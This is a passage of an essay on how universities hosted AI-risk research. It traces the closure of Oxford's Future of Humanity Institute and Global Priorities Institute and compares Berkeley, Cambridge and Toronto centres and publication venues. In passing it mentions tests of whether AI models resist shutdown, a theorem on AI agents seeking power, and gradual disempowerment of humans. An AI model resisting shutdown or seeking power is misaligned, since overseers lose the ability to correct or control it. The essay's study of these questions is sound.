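The university homes therefore suited some kinds of fairness research better than others. Computer scientists could easily accept a result like Chouldechova's because it was a theorem about a classifier. A history of the ideas that motivate AI companies was harder to accept because it gave them nothing to prove or measure, and it criticised people they knew. As with AI safety, computer scientists first accepted the parts that looked like computer science, though here they may have been protecting their community as well as their standards.

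### Did catastrophic risk lack evidence?

Metcalf has a simpler explanation for why the two fields were treated differently. He told Hendrix that the beliefs behind much work on catastrophic AI risk are "ungrounded in science" and concern a future too remote to plan for. Burrell preferred to ask how well a particular tool does a particular job, such as diagnosing a disease, because people can understand and control a tool with a narrow purpose. Others have argued that worrying about loss of control assumes abilities that the systems in use often lack. On this view, universities were right to be slower to take up catastrophic risk, regardless of how their departments were organized.

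When fairness research took off, it had much more evidence to work with than safety research did. Chouldechova analyzed scores and outcomes for thousands of people, while "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" illustrated its problems with an imaginary cleaning robot. Safety research later grew as models became capable enough to test, which also fits Metcalf's explanation.

Weak evidence doesn't easily explain why the papers in *First Monday* also had trouble getting published. Metcalf describes them as empirical work based on historical and sociological evidence, and they concern companies that exist. Philosophers and economists, meanwhile, published work on AI takeover and AI races without having to show that a catastrophe was likely. Weak evidence therefore explains well why computer scientists held back, but it is a poor explanation for disciplines that don't rely on experiments.

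Universities generally don't wait for a disaster before they study it. Political scientists have studied nuclear war for decades, although no two states have ever used nuclear weapons against each other. But they knew that the weapons existed and what one could do to a city. Schlatter's shutdown tests are only a first step towards evidence of this kind for AI.

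## Two institutes in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, the equivalent of a department elsewhere, housed research on catastrophic risk from 2005, long before anyone had tested whether AI models would resist shutdown. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) lasted almost nineteen years. The Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which opened in 2018, worked on some of the same questions but wrote mostly for philosophers and economists. Both have closed. Because they shared a faculty and a major funder, we can compare them to see whether unusual research is safer in a university when other academics can easily recognise it as scholarship.

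### From three researchers to forty

FHI started with money from the IT entrepreneur James Martin, who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, according to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a magazine history based partly on interviews with former staff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had come to the faculty as a postdoctoral fellow, learned that Martin planned to fund research on the future and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift funded a few people for three years.

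In his history of FHI, Anders Sandberg says that academics from outside the institute sat on its appointment panels, so some of its early recruits had to be people whose work would make sense to them. In the shorter *Thoughts at the End of an Era* (2024), he recalls that he seemed to impress his interviewers in 2005 with his knowledge of several fields and his ability to design web pages.

In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognise. They wrote some on topics they thought less important, because such papers brought in money and helped the institute fit in. Their first major project, with money from the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement. Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books.

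The table shows most of FHI's later funding, as Sandberg reports it. It leaves out a €2 million grant from the European Research Council and $1.8 million that the Future of Life Institute awarded to FHI researchers in 2015.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, technology programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
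| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant was more than three times the total of the first four rows. It also came with fewer conditions. Amlin had paid FHI to study whether insurers were exposed to the same errors because they used the same catastrophe models. Sandberg thought this research was useful but not a natural fit for the institute. With Open Philanthropy's money, FHI no longer needed such projects.

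Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, plus interns and visitors. According to Ough, it had become larger than the faculty that housed it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Its researchers did not have to teach, and over time they felt less pressure to publish in the usual academic places. A philosophy department normally justifies its posts by teaching students and publishing philosophy, but the fastest-growing part of FHI's staff did neither for the faculty.

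### Where the philosophy faculty mattered

FHI's home in a single discipline had its clearest effect on hiring. Sandberg writes that senior hires whose own discipline belonged to another faculty were "nearly impossible to arrange". He doesn't say which rule or person was responsible, but the difficulty resembles that of a joint appointment. The philosophers would have had to judge a senior biologist or computer scientist themselves, or persuade another faculty to share the post. FHI also found it very hard to hire people without a conventional academic career. Sandberg says the requirement for such a career worked against minorities and in some cases practically prevented FHI from hiring people from under-represented groups.

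Bostrom told Ough that the faculty's attitude to hiring came from centuries of teaching the same sort of philosophy. In his caricature, the faculty appoints someone to teach ancient philosophy, and when that person retires 40 years later, it appoints someone else to teach the same subject. He wanted FHI to be able to change topics as new ones became important. This is a fair description of the difference, although the faculty's approach benefits a student who wants to learn about Aristotle.

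FHI probably caused some of its own trouble with senior hires. Because dismissing people at Oxford is almost impossible, FHI gave researchers two- or three-year contracts and, by Sandberg's rough estimate, offered extensions to 30% of them. In an online discussion of Sandberg's history, the philosopher Richard Chappell pointed out that mid-career academics would seldom leave a tenured post for such a contract, especially if they had families. An established economist might therefore have turned FHI down even if the faculty had been eager to appoint one.

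The faculty also handled FHI's money. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account within the faculty. Carrick Flynn, who did the work, later confirmed the number. FHI's staff jokingly made 308 emails a unit of work called "the Oxford". If each email took five minutes to read or write, moving the money took more than three working days.

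Administrative difficulties sometimes stopped research altogether. Early in the pandemic, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a project that forecast the spread of COVID-19. He wanted to extend it to the whole world, and a philanthropic funder offered to pay. Ough reports that the university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the extension never happened.

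These problems had less to do with philosophy as a discipline, since a chemistry institute that wanted to pay outside programmers quickly might have met the same rules. But a humanities faculty rarely runs an organisation of 40 people, so the Faculty of Philosophy probably had fewer administrators used to large grants than a science department would. That may be one reason FHI's senior staff discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics. The transfer did not happen, and some staff suspected that the philosophers had sabotaged it, but Ough gives no evidence that they did.

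### The freeze and the closure

The closing statement on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) website says that the philosophy faculty froze the institute's fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. Ough, who attributes the hiring freeze to the university, writes that it came late that year and shocked FHI's staff. Every former staff member he spoke to believed that these measures were meant to throttle the institute's work. Chappell called a freeze on fundraising extremely unusual, and departments do seldom object when their members bring in money.

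FHI had been unable to spend a large part of its £13.3 million grant, which was the largest donation in the faculty's history at the time. Sandberg blames the faculty's limited capacity to process new appointments, and then the freeze. An anonymous participant in the discussion of his history estimated that FHI still had at least £10 million in 2020. If that is roughly right, the ban on hiring did most of the harm, because FHI had little immediate need to raise more money.

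FHI's short contracts made the hiring freeze much more harmful. A group of tenured professors would have lost few members in a freeze of this length. But suppose an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts and renews 30% of them. If it can't hire anyone new, only 12 people remain after three years, even if it dismisses nobody. FHI's actual numbers must have differed, because the university allowed some exceptions and some people left early for other jobs. Still, by June 2022 its headcount was back to its 2017 level.

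FHI's staff asked Open Philanthropy to urge Oxford's vice-chancellor to give the institute more autonomy, which by their account annoyed the university. They considered appointing a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom directed its research. They also thought about joining one of Oxford's colleges or leaving the university, as the governance group had done in 2021, but were reluctant to lose their association with Oxford.

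In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. The following March, according to Ough, the AI researcher Lewis Hammond learned that FHI was closing when a university IT worker asked for his computer back. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

### Whose fault it was

The faculty has not made its reasons public. Oxford told Ough that it regularly considers the best structures for research and decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field" and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. Several former staff said that relations got worse after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018, but the chair declined to comment. Nearly everything we know about the dispute therefore comes from people who worked at FHI.

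Accounts differ on who was to blame. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an FHI administrator who dealt with the faculty for four years, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He thought Bostrom's poor handling of the relationship was probably the largest single cause of FHI's closure. He also disliked FHI's habit of praising administrators who worked extreme hours. He thought the institute should have fixed the problems that made those hours necessary, and that this was still possible when he worked there.

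Flynn took nearly the opposite view and wrote that "FHI died because Oxford killed it". Both men had done administrative work for the institute, so their disagreement is not simply one between researchers and administrators. Ó hÉigeartaigh's account is especially useful because he criticises his own side, but he worked at FHI mainly in its earlier years and can tell us less about events after 2018.

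The offences Ough lists are small. FHI's staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without completing risk assessments. Once they bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. None of this seems a good reason to close a research institute. Still, a small office that has to keep correcting such things, for an organisation larger than the faculty, could reasonably lose patience.

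Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led FHI's programme for young researchers, made a more serious criticism when he resigned in August 2021. In a letter that Ough read, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put too little effort into communicating with his staff. He thought Bostrom had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university, and that this had hurt the institute. The letter was gentle and meant for colleagues and allies, but somebody passed it to the faculty. Bostrom believed the leak set back FHI's dealings with the administration by about a year.

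Sandberg's own list of FHI's failures supports much of this. He writes that FHI invested too little in university politics to build a stable relationship with the faculty, several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages, and kept working informally for too long as it grew. *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, as quoted on the forum LessWrong in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, compares Oxford to a coral reef with many small holes where odd fish can hide. FHI outgrew its hole, and then had to either enlarge it and upset the neighbours or stay exposed.

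Bad management and the department system can both be part of the explanation. Bostrom's neglect of the philosophers did so much damage because they controlled his hiring and his bank account. An independent non-profit would have had other people to keep happy, such as its donors, but it would not have needed approval from a faculty that worked on different questions. Still, FHI was in the philosophy faculty from the start, and a director who accepts that arrangement can be expected to spend some time on relations with the philosophers.

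Bostrom's old email is a weaker explanation. In 1996 he told an online discussion list that he thought black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to show how others would hear that claim. In January 2023, when he learned that someone was about to publish the email, he released it himself with an apology, which some of his staff thought was bad. The university suspended him while it investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere.

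By then the hiring freeze was more than two years old, so the email can't have caused it. Bostrom asked whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and says that the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted him. The affair may still have harmed FHI's chances of survival. For about seven months Bostrom could not work for the institute or contact his colleagues, and staff told Ough that the university refused to discuss FHI's future with anyone else because that was a matter for the director. Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, had also collapsed a few months before the affair, though after the freeze began. He was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and his disgrace affected the reputation of many connected with it, including FHI.

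According to Bostrom, the university said it closed FHI because it lacked the "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. This is believable for 2020, since even Sandberg says the faculty had too few administrators to handle all the hiring that the 2018 grant would have paid for. It is less convincing for 2024, when FHI had far fewer people to manage. Perhaps the faculty expected a revived institute to grow again, or no longer wanted the work.

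The philosophers also seem to have thought little of FHI's research. An academic from another department told Ough that he or she had that impression. Niel Bowerman, once FHI's assistant director, said that the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". This gap grew as FHI's funding came with fewer obligations. The philosophers' low opinion could reflect stigma or an ordinary judgement about what counts as good philosophy. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, said in his eulogy for the institute that its death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. That seems right, although the freeze did the most to make the end likely.

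### The Global Priorities Institute

GPI opened in January 2018, when FHI was close to its peak. According to EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute*, it began with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and a promise of another £2 million from two private donors. It studied how someone who wants to do as much good as possible should decide what to do. This led it to work on human extinction, the distant future and AI. GPI said on its website that it favoured projects unlikely to come from "the normal run of academic research".

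But the methods of the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) were much closer to ordinary academic work. According to its *History of GPI*, one of its aims was to get more academics to take up its questions, which gave it a strong reason to write in the way they expected. Of the 40 items GPI lists under ethics and future generations, 19 were published or forthcoming in journals, and seven more were chapters in academic books. They include papers in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and *The Journal of Philosophy*. One, in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, challenges the idea that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, which Bostrom had done much to popularise. A philosopher who disliked effective altruism could still see that GPI published people who argued against the movement's central claims.

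GPI also handled a second discipline differently. It ran a joint seminar for philosophers and economists and a lecture series for each field, named after the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit and the economist Tony Atkinson. Its founding director, Hilary Greaves, was a philosophy professor at Oxford, and the next director, Eva Vivalt, was an economist. According to Vivalt's *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, she was taking leave from the University of Toronto and would return in the autumn to teach there. Her tenure line remained with economists in Canada, so GPI could have a senior economist in charge without asking the philosophers to give her a permanent post.

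Affiliates helped in a similar way. Affiliates or outside contributors wrote all the papers on GPI's publication list that appeared in the *American Economic Review*, *Econometrica* and the *Journal of Political Economy*, which are among the most prestigious journals in economics. GPI's own economists also published in good journals, but about half of their listed papers were still working papers when the institute closed. The list is a better guide to how many economists GPI could interest in its questions than to how many it could employ.

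The two institutes also differed in how they trained young researchers. FHI thought that applicants for its jobs were too attached to narrow topics, so in 2018 it started a programme that gave young researchers two years to explore more widely. GPI ran a predoctoral programme in economics, a research job that people take before applying for a doctorate. It lists 14 placements for its alumni, including two at Chicago and one each at MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. An economics department would immediately recognise these placements as success. The young researchers at FHI may have learned at least as much, but their two years did not lead as directly to a doctorate in any one field.

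GPI closed at the end of July 2025. *History of GPI* gives no reason, and a public explanation from the university or the funders is hard to find. Open Philanthropy says it followed a February 2023 grant to GPI with two more for running costs, worth £2,395,000 in all. GPI therefore relied on donors for at least part of its basic expenses, but this doesn't show that it ran out of money. The faculty might have closed it, or its leaders might have decided to stop.

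### What academic respectability protected

GPI also closed, after seven and a half years. FHI, despite its quarrels, had lasted more than twice as long. In November 2024, less than nine months before GPI closed, it had seemed to be faring better than FHI had. Ough wrote then that GPI had survived the philosophy faculty's bureaucracy, and described it as less zany than FHI and "more academically legible", meaning that academics could more easily tell what it was doing and how well. A participant in the LessWrong discussion also thought GPI had handled Oxford better.

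The two institutes still provide some evidence that legible research makes for easier relations with a department. GPI was in the same faculty as FHI and shared some of its unusual concerns, yet had no comparable public quarrel with the philosophers. FHI's own history also supports this. It published conventionally in its early years, when the faculty seems to have left it in peace, and the worst conflicts came after it could afford not to. But FHI also grew to 40 people during that time, and the philosophers may have objected more to its size than to the style of its papers. GPI also had different directors, and people who complete paperwork such as risk assessments tend to have fewer quarrels with administrators, whatever they publish.

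To keep the institute going, FHI's early staff wrote papers that were recognizable as academic work but that they considered less relevant. GPI's philosophers seem to have done this less, since many of them worked on questions that were both respectable and important to them.

GPI's approach did not make the institute permanent. A journal article helps its author with any department that later considers hiring them, but it doesn't give the author's institute a permanent budget or a tenure line. David Thorstad could take his papers to Vanderbilt, and the predoctoral researchers could take their training to Chicago or MIT, but the institute had no similar place to go.

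Many of FHI's people found work too, though more often at AI companies, in government or at non-profits, where journal publications matter less. Ord was an exception, and by late 2024 he was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, which had paid for FHI's first three years.

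## Research centres at other universities

FHI and GPI were research centres inside a humanities faculty, and both relied on donors. A university can also build a centre around professors who already have tenure, or use one to link people from many departments. The design affects which staff keep their jobs when grants end.

### What a centre can do

A research centre can usually raise money, hire people for as long as the money lasts, run workshops, and give visitors a desk and an affiliation. Duke University found that its university-wide institutes also paid for early work by teams from several departments and added to the start-up funds that attract new professors. Duke's Global Health Institute became good at managing international grants, the sort of administrative help FHI lacked.

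But a centre usually can't grant tenure or admit doctoral students. For example, the computer scientist Emma Pierson belongs to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but in its *Our People* listing she asks prospective doctoral students to apply to the university and mention her name.

A centre may also struggle to continue after its funding ends, even when the funding comes from the university. Duke reduced central spending on its institutes after a review in 2017–18. In 2020 the provost asked a committee of professors where to cut further, and whether to merge or close any institutes. A department is harder to close because students are taking its degrees.

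Centres can offer their own degrees. Some people at Duke worried about degree programmes "unmoored from tenure-track faculty", and suspected that institutes might run them to justify their own existence. Duke's Institute for Brain Sciences avoided this problem by moving its neuroscience major to the Department of Psychology and Neuroscience, so the major no longer needs the institute to survive.

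### Berkeley's centre and its department

Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, founded CHAI in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* describes a launch grant of $5,555,550 over five years. Open Philanthropy hoped a well-funded centre at a major university would secure a place for safety research within machine learning. Russell estimated the centre could spend up to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year, so the grant, which averaged about $1.1 million a year, covered only part of his plan. Open Philanthropy understood that he would not announce such a centre without substantial new funding.

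CHAI's senior members did not depend on the centre for their salaries. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell 2022) lists nine faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and others, about 25 doctoral students, a few postdocs and five staff. If the donations had stopped, departments would still have employed the professors, and the students would have stayed enrolled, though their supervisors would have had to find other funding for them. The postdocs and staff would have been the most likely to lose their jobs. At FHI, by contrast, nearly everyone was on a short contract.

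CHAI's research scientists are in a similar position to FHI's. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist* (2026) advertises a one-year post at the centre, to be extended only if the person performs well and the funding continues. The scientist would help guide doctoral students, whose degrees take much longer than a year, but a student whose mentor left would still have a professor as adviser.

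The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an organisation outside the university, employs some of the people who work at CHAI, including Russell's assistant. Open Philanthropy gave BERI $705,000 over two years, partly for machine learning researchers whom BERI had hired to work with the centre. An outside employer can probably hire faster than a university, and this arrangement may have spared CHAI some of the paperwork that exhausted FHI's staff.

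In January 2021, before the launch grant ran out, Open Philanthropy recommended another $11,955,246 over five years. The centre was still active after that period, and CHAI invited about 250 people to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). Donors can commit for longer than five years, however. The Leverhulme Trust had promised Russell about $1.5 million over ten years, long enough for a new assistant professor to reach a tenure decision.

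Open Philanthropy's two grants to CHAI total about $17.5 million, roughly what FHI's £13.3 million grant was worth in 2018, so the amount of money doesn't explain why CHAI survived and FHI closed. Relations with the host university are a better explanation. Russell had chaired Berkeley's department of electrical engineering and computer sciences. Anca Dragan, another CHAI professor, had helped found the Berkeley AI Research Lab, which houses CHAI, and CHAI's executive director also handles outreach for the lab. The people who ran CHAI were therefore well placed to look after its interests. Bostrom, by contrast, led an institute that had outgrown a faculty with different priorities.

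CHAI's research was also easier for its hosts to recognise. Russell wrote that the centre aimed most of its papers at the most selective conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics, because he wanted its approach to become normal in the field rather than stay within a "relatively small and cloistered AI safety community". In the 18 months to the end of 2021, its researchers published 54 papers. Some were about catastrophic risk, including one that proved theorems on why agents with many different goals would tend to seek power. NeurIPS selected it for a spotlight presentation. Others improved ordinary learning algorithms, and a computer science department would have valued them whatever the researchers thought about AI risk.

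This close fit with one department left less room for other disciplines. CHAI lists ten faculty members, eight of them computer scientists. The other two, Tom Griffiths and Tania Lombrozo, are psychologists who were at Berkeley when the centre opened. Griffiths is now at Princeton, and Lombrozo was due to move there in 2018. The centre could not replace them by itself, because the psychology department decides which psychologists Berkeley hires.

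Russell did work with other departments. In 2020 he taught a graduate course with professors of economics and philosophy on making decisions for many people at once, and the chair of Berkeley's philosophy department later became an affiliate. Such links are useful and require little from the other departments, but they don't oblige those departments to consider AI risk when they next hire.

### Where Berkeley's researchers went

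CHAI's alumni list shows where people found work afterwards. It includes 18 who came as doctoral students, postdocs or research fellows.

| Job on the alumni list | Former doctoral students | Former postdocs and fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant professor | 3 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta or Cruise | 6 | 1 |
| AI safety organisation | 5 | 0 |
| Other | 1 | 0 |

The five professors went to MIT, Princeton, Stanford, Oregon State and the University of Southern California. Where the list names a department, it is computer science or electrical engineering. All five still had to pass a tenure review. The list omits at least one graduate, Andrea Bajcsy, who became a professor at Carnegie Mellon (Russell, 2023, *Progress Report*).

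These are good results for a small centre, but CHAI may deserve only part of the credit. The three former doctoral students who became professors had started at Berkeley in 2012 or 2013, before the centre existed. Of the eight former students listed as starting in 2016 or later, none is a professor. Later graduates have had less time to find professorships and probably had better offers from companies. Bajcsy is a recent exception. Still, Berkeley was already training future computer science professors, and the centre seems to have given some of them a new topic without changing how they got jobs.

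The two students with the most mixed training had different careers from the others. Thomas Krendl Gilbert's doctorate was in machine ethics and epistemology, and Vael Gates's was in neuroscience, focusing on computer models of the mind. Both then took postdocs at interdisciplinary units, Gilbert at Cornell Tech's Digital Life Initiative and Gates at two Stanford centres. By the time of the alumni list, Gilbert was running the organisation Hortus AI and Gates was head of community at FAR.AI. Either may have preferred this to a professorship, but their careers are what one would expect if a centre can offer an unusual researcher a few years of work and no department is ready to offer a permanent post.

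### Cambridge's centres move under one roof

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) started with very few researchers. According to the encyclopedia article *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set it up in 2012. Its first postdocs arrived only in September 2015, and CSER says it then grew quickly to a full-time team of fourteen. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016.

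CSER depends much more than CHAI on its own employees. Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) keeps a list of CSER's staff, *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, which consists largely of research associates, senior research associates and managers. Research associates at British universities usually have fixed-term contracts, and if a grant ends, they have no department to return to.

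Charlotte Hammer, a member of CSER, has a more promising title, Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience. It names a set of problems instead of the usual discipline, so Cambridge has shown that a university can create such a post. However, Hammer specialises in health security, which is close to public health and medicine. A similar post for someone who studied loss of control over AI would be stronger evidence that universities can accommodate this research.

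In November 2023 Cambridge put the two centres and a third, the Centre for Human-Inspired AI, into a new Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute described itself as an umbrella under which each centre would continue its own work. It belongs to the School of Arts and Humanities, and according to a university advertisement, its manager reports to an official of the School. An institute that answers directly to a School should have less trouble than FHI did in hiring senior people from other disciplines.

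Even so, some of the centres' work fits poorly in the School. The University of Cambridge's examples of their research included computer vision for self-driving cars and the effect of volcanoes on global communications. CSER also studies biological and environmental risks. A volcanologist at the institute can write for a wide audience, but would probably still have to seek a professorship in earth sciences.

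The new institute also planned to offer more master's and doctoral programmes, on the ethics of technology and on human-centred robotics. These could make the centres more secure than an umbrella alone would. Students pay fees, and a degree that runs every year gives the institute a reason to ask for permanent teachers, much as undergraduate majors do for departments. But if the institute gains students without permanent posts, the programmes will depend on people who may leave before their students finish, a risk that people at Duke identified. A doctoral student may need three or four years, so a researcher with a two-year contract can't promise to supervise the whole degree.

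The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* lists 27 people. It is unclear how many have permanent posts, or whether the merger saved any jobs. CSER's director, Sonja Amadae, is also Professor of International and Global History, so here, as at Berkeley, a senior person in an interdisciplinary centre is also a professor in a more familiar field.

### Toronto's links between professors

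The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto mostly connects professors who already have posts elsewhere in the university. Its director, David Lie, works on computing, law and public policy. At the institute's 2025 conference, he said that engineers often hesitate to work with lawyers. He had found by working with Lisa Austin, of Toronto's law faculty, that the two professions were quite similar, because both solve problems, engineers with technology and lawyers with language.

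The conference was an attempt to create more such partnerships. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Absolutely Interdisciplinary 2025 explores new frontiers in AI research*, a philosopher led the session on AI governance, and a legal scholar led one on who is responsible when AI systems act without direct human supervision. Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher at the AI company Cohere, argued that the computing power used to train a model is an increasingly poor guide to how dangerous it is. Many proposals for laws and treaties rely on that measure, so a lawyer in the audience could learn of a serious technical objection to it before using it in an argument.

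In another talk, David Duvenaud, who holds one of the institute's chairs, warned of "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence over markets and governments as AI improves, with no clear moment at which control passes to machines. He said dealing with this would require "understanding our entire civilization". A computer scientist can explain why companies might replace workers with AI, but would need a political scientist's help to judge whether a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would still listen to them.

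Toronto's design is the safest of the three for the professors. If the Schwartz Reisman Institute closed, its professors would presumably lose a title, some research money and an annual conference, but keep their jobs. Their students would be safe for the same reason. Duvenaud also holds a chair at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute.

The drawback is that the institute changes less. A law student and a computer science student who meet at the conference can write a paper together, but each still needs a supervisor and examiners in an existing field. Lie and Austin could work together because a department had already hired each of them. Such an institute can help most where departments have already appointed people with some interest in the subject, and least in a field such as agent foundations, which has few professors to link.

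### Shelter and excuses

Sandberg's comparison of Oxford to a coral reef suggests a good argument for centres, that they shelter people whom departments would overlook. Andrew Critch may be an example. He has worked on program games, and is also interested in logical uncertainty and races between AI companies. CHAI employs him part-time as a research scientist, and Russell counts the work on program games among the centre's fundamental results.

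CHAI reports, however, that Critch received offers of university posts in mathematics, mathematical biosciences and philosophy, so departments did not simply reject him. We don't know whether they wanted him for his work on AI or for his other mathematics. CHAI at least let him work openly on AI risk. It did the same for Brian Judge, who has a doctorate in political science and became a full-time policy fellow there in 2022. A computer science department would have had little reason to employ a political scientist.

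A less favourable view is that centres give departments an excuse not to change. If Berkeley has a centre for safe AI, its economics and philosophy departments can send interested students there and fill their own vacancies as before. The university can advertise its interest in the subject without asking any department to give up a post.

Duke's experience suggests that this is not the main effect of centres, because the departments near them also changed. A Duke committee concluded that by 2021 the university's departments and schools could do more interdisciplinary research and teaching than ever before, and that its institutes accounted for only a fraction of the total. The committee included the vice provost for interdisciplinary studies, who had some interest in a positive result, but it also reported criticism. A survey of randomly chosen professors produced a much higher share of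 critical comments about the institutes than an open invitation to comment, which several institutes had publicised among their own supporters. Even in the survey, favourable comments outnumbered critical ones.

Berkeley also provides some evidence against the excuse, because having a centre did not prevent the university from employing another safety researcher. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the advisers who reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy, is a professor there but is not on CHAI's faculty list. Open Philanthropy has recommended $2,587,634 to buy computing power for his lab and Berkeley colleagues, and a separate gift of $775,000 for Dragan's lab. These grants also show that a professor with a tenure line can raise money for safety research without a centre, so centres matter more to researchers who don't have a tenure line.

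Russell believed that CHAI's conference papers had helped make AI safety respectable within mainstream AI. He was reporting on his own centre, and the arrival of capable language models probably did more. But former members of CHAI now teach in several computing and engineering departments, where they could go on supervising students and voting on appointments even if the centre closed.

Similar changes that could be credited to any of these centres are much harder to find in philosophy, economics or law departments. The one-year post that Berkeley advertised in 2026 illustrates the difference, since the ideal applicant had a doctorate in computer science, mathematics or statistics and was fluent in a non-technical discipline such as philosophy or policy. The invented candidate with papers in all three areas would have been unusually well qualified. She could have done the work she was trained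 for, but would soon have needed another grant or a department willing to hire her.

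## Where cross-disciplinary AI risk papers were published

Any department considering the hypothetical candidate would look at where she had published. Journals and conferences reject many papers before anyone checks whether their claims are true, and a paper that combines several fields can be rejected at that stage for more reasons.

An editor first checks whether a paper fits the venue's scope and length limit and uses a method that readers expect. If it doesn't, the editor can reject it without sending it to referees, which academics call a desk rejection. Otherwise the editor chooses referees, and a referee trained in one field tends to apply that field's standards to the whole paper.

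Suppose the candidate writes a 40-page paper that proves a theorem about shutdown, tests it on a small model, and recommends a clause for an AI treaty. Four kinds of venue could reject it without finding a mistake. It is about four times too long for a machine learning conference. A philosophy journal might have room for it but no referee who could judge the experiment. Editors at an economics journal would ask what it adds to economics. The student editors of a law review would welcome the length and the treaty clause, but they probably couldn't check the theorem.

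### Four kinds of venue

The table gives rough norms, and individual venues differ.

| Venue | Usual length | Time to a first decision | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning conference | 8 or 9 pages, plus appendices | Three or four months | Other researchers in the field, many with papers of their own under review |
| Philosophy journal | 20 to 35 pages | Several months | An editor and one or two philosophers |
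| American law review | 50 pages or more | Often a few weeks | Law students |
| Economics journal | 30 to 50 pages, plus appendices | Several months, often followed by long revisions | An editor and two or three economists |

Authors may send an article to many American law reviews at once, but the other three fields expect them to try one venue at a time. If each journal took as long as *Philosophical Studies* took to accept Thornley's theorems, an author who tried three in turn would wait more than fifteen months. That delay could make an experiment on a current model out of date but wouldn't make a theorem any less true, so slow journals suit agent foundations better than they suit tests of AI models.

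Conferences are faster, but the founders of a new journal complain in *An Alignment Journal* that conference reviewers are rushed, weakly motivated and drawn from a restricted pool. Conferences handle submissions in batches and can ask the authors in each batch to review one another's papers, which works well when the papers are similar. But a paper on program games could easily go to someone who has never studied game theory.

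### What journal rankings do to work between fields

Authors can also lose credit after publication, if evaluators judge a paper by its journal's rank. In *How journal rankings can suppress interdisciplinary research*, Rafols, Leydesdorff and colleagues (2011) measured this effect in Britain by comparing three leading business schools with three units in innovation studies, a social science that examines the origins and effects of innovation. Many innovation units had links with business schools, so a panel of business scholars was likely to assess their work when the government distributed research money.

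The Association of Business Schools sorts journals into five ranks, from 1 to 4*. Rafols and colleagues gave the ranks one to five points and averaged the points over each unit's papers from 2006 to 2010. They measured the diversity of those papers by the subjects of the journals that published them, using the formula that Leahey and colleagues applied to scientists' references.

| Unit | Diversity | Average journal score | Papers in ranked journals | Citations per paper |
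|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh (innovation) | 0.81 | 2.82 | 43% | 2.69 |
| Sussex (innovation) | 0.78 | 2.65 | 51% | 5.11 |
| Manchester (innovation) | 0.73 | 2.54 | 74% | 3.50 |
| Imperial (business) | 0.72 | 3.36 | 69% | 5.30 |
| Warwick (business) | 0.68 | 3.01 | 79% | 2.91 |
| London (business) | 0.60 | 3.92 | 93% | 5.04 |

All three innovation units had more diverse publications and lower journal scores than any of the business schools, but they did not have clearly fewer citations. Other researchers cited Sussex's papers about as often as London's, although Sussex's journal score was 1.3 points lower. The journal ranking explains much of the gap in scores. The 21 journals in its top rank concentrate on management, business and finance, while the lower ranks also include sociology, geography, psychology and some subjects close to engineering.

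The averages also overstate the innovation units' performance because they leave out papers in journals that the association did not rank. If those papers counted as zero, Edinburgh's score would fall to about 1.2 and London's only to 3.6. A researcher who has to submit four papers from ranked journals would need to write about nine at Edinburgh's rate and four or five at London's.

The funding formula then magnified differences in rank. A paper at rank 1 earned nothing, while papers at ranks 2, 3 and 4 earned one, three and nine units of funding respectively. The assessment panels did not officially use journal ranks, but other studies found that these ranks predicted the panels' 2008 results better than anything else.

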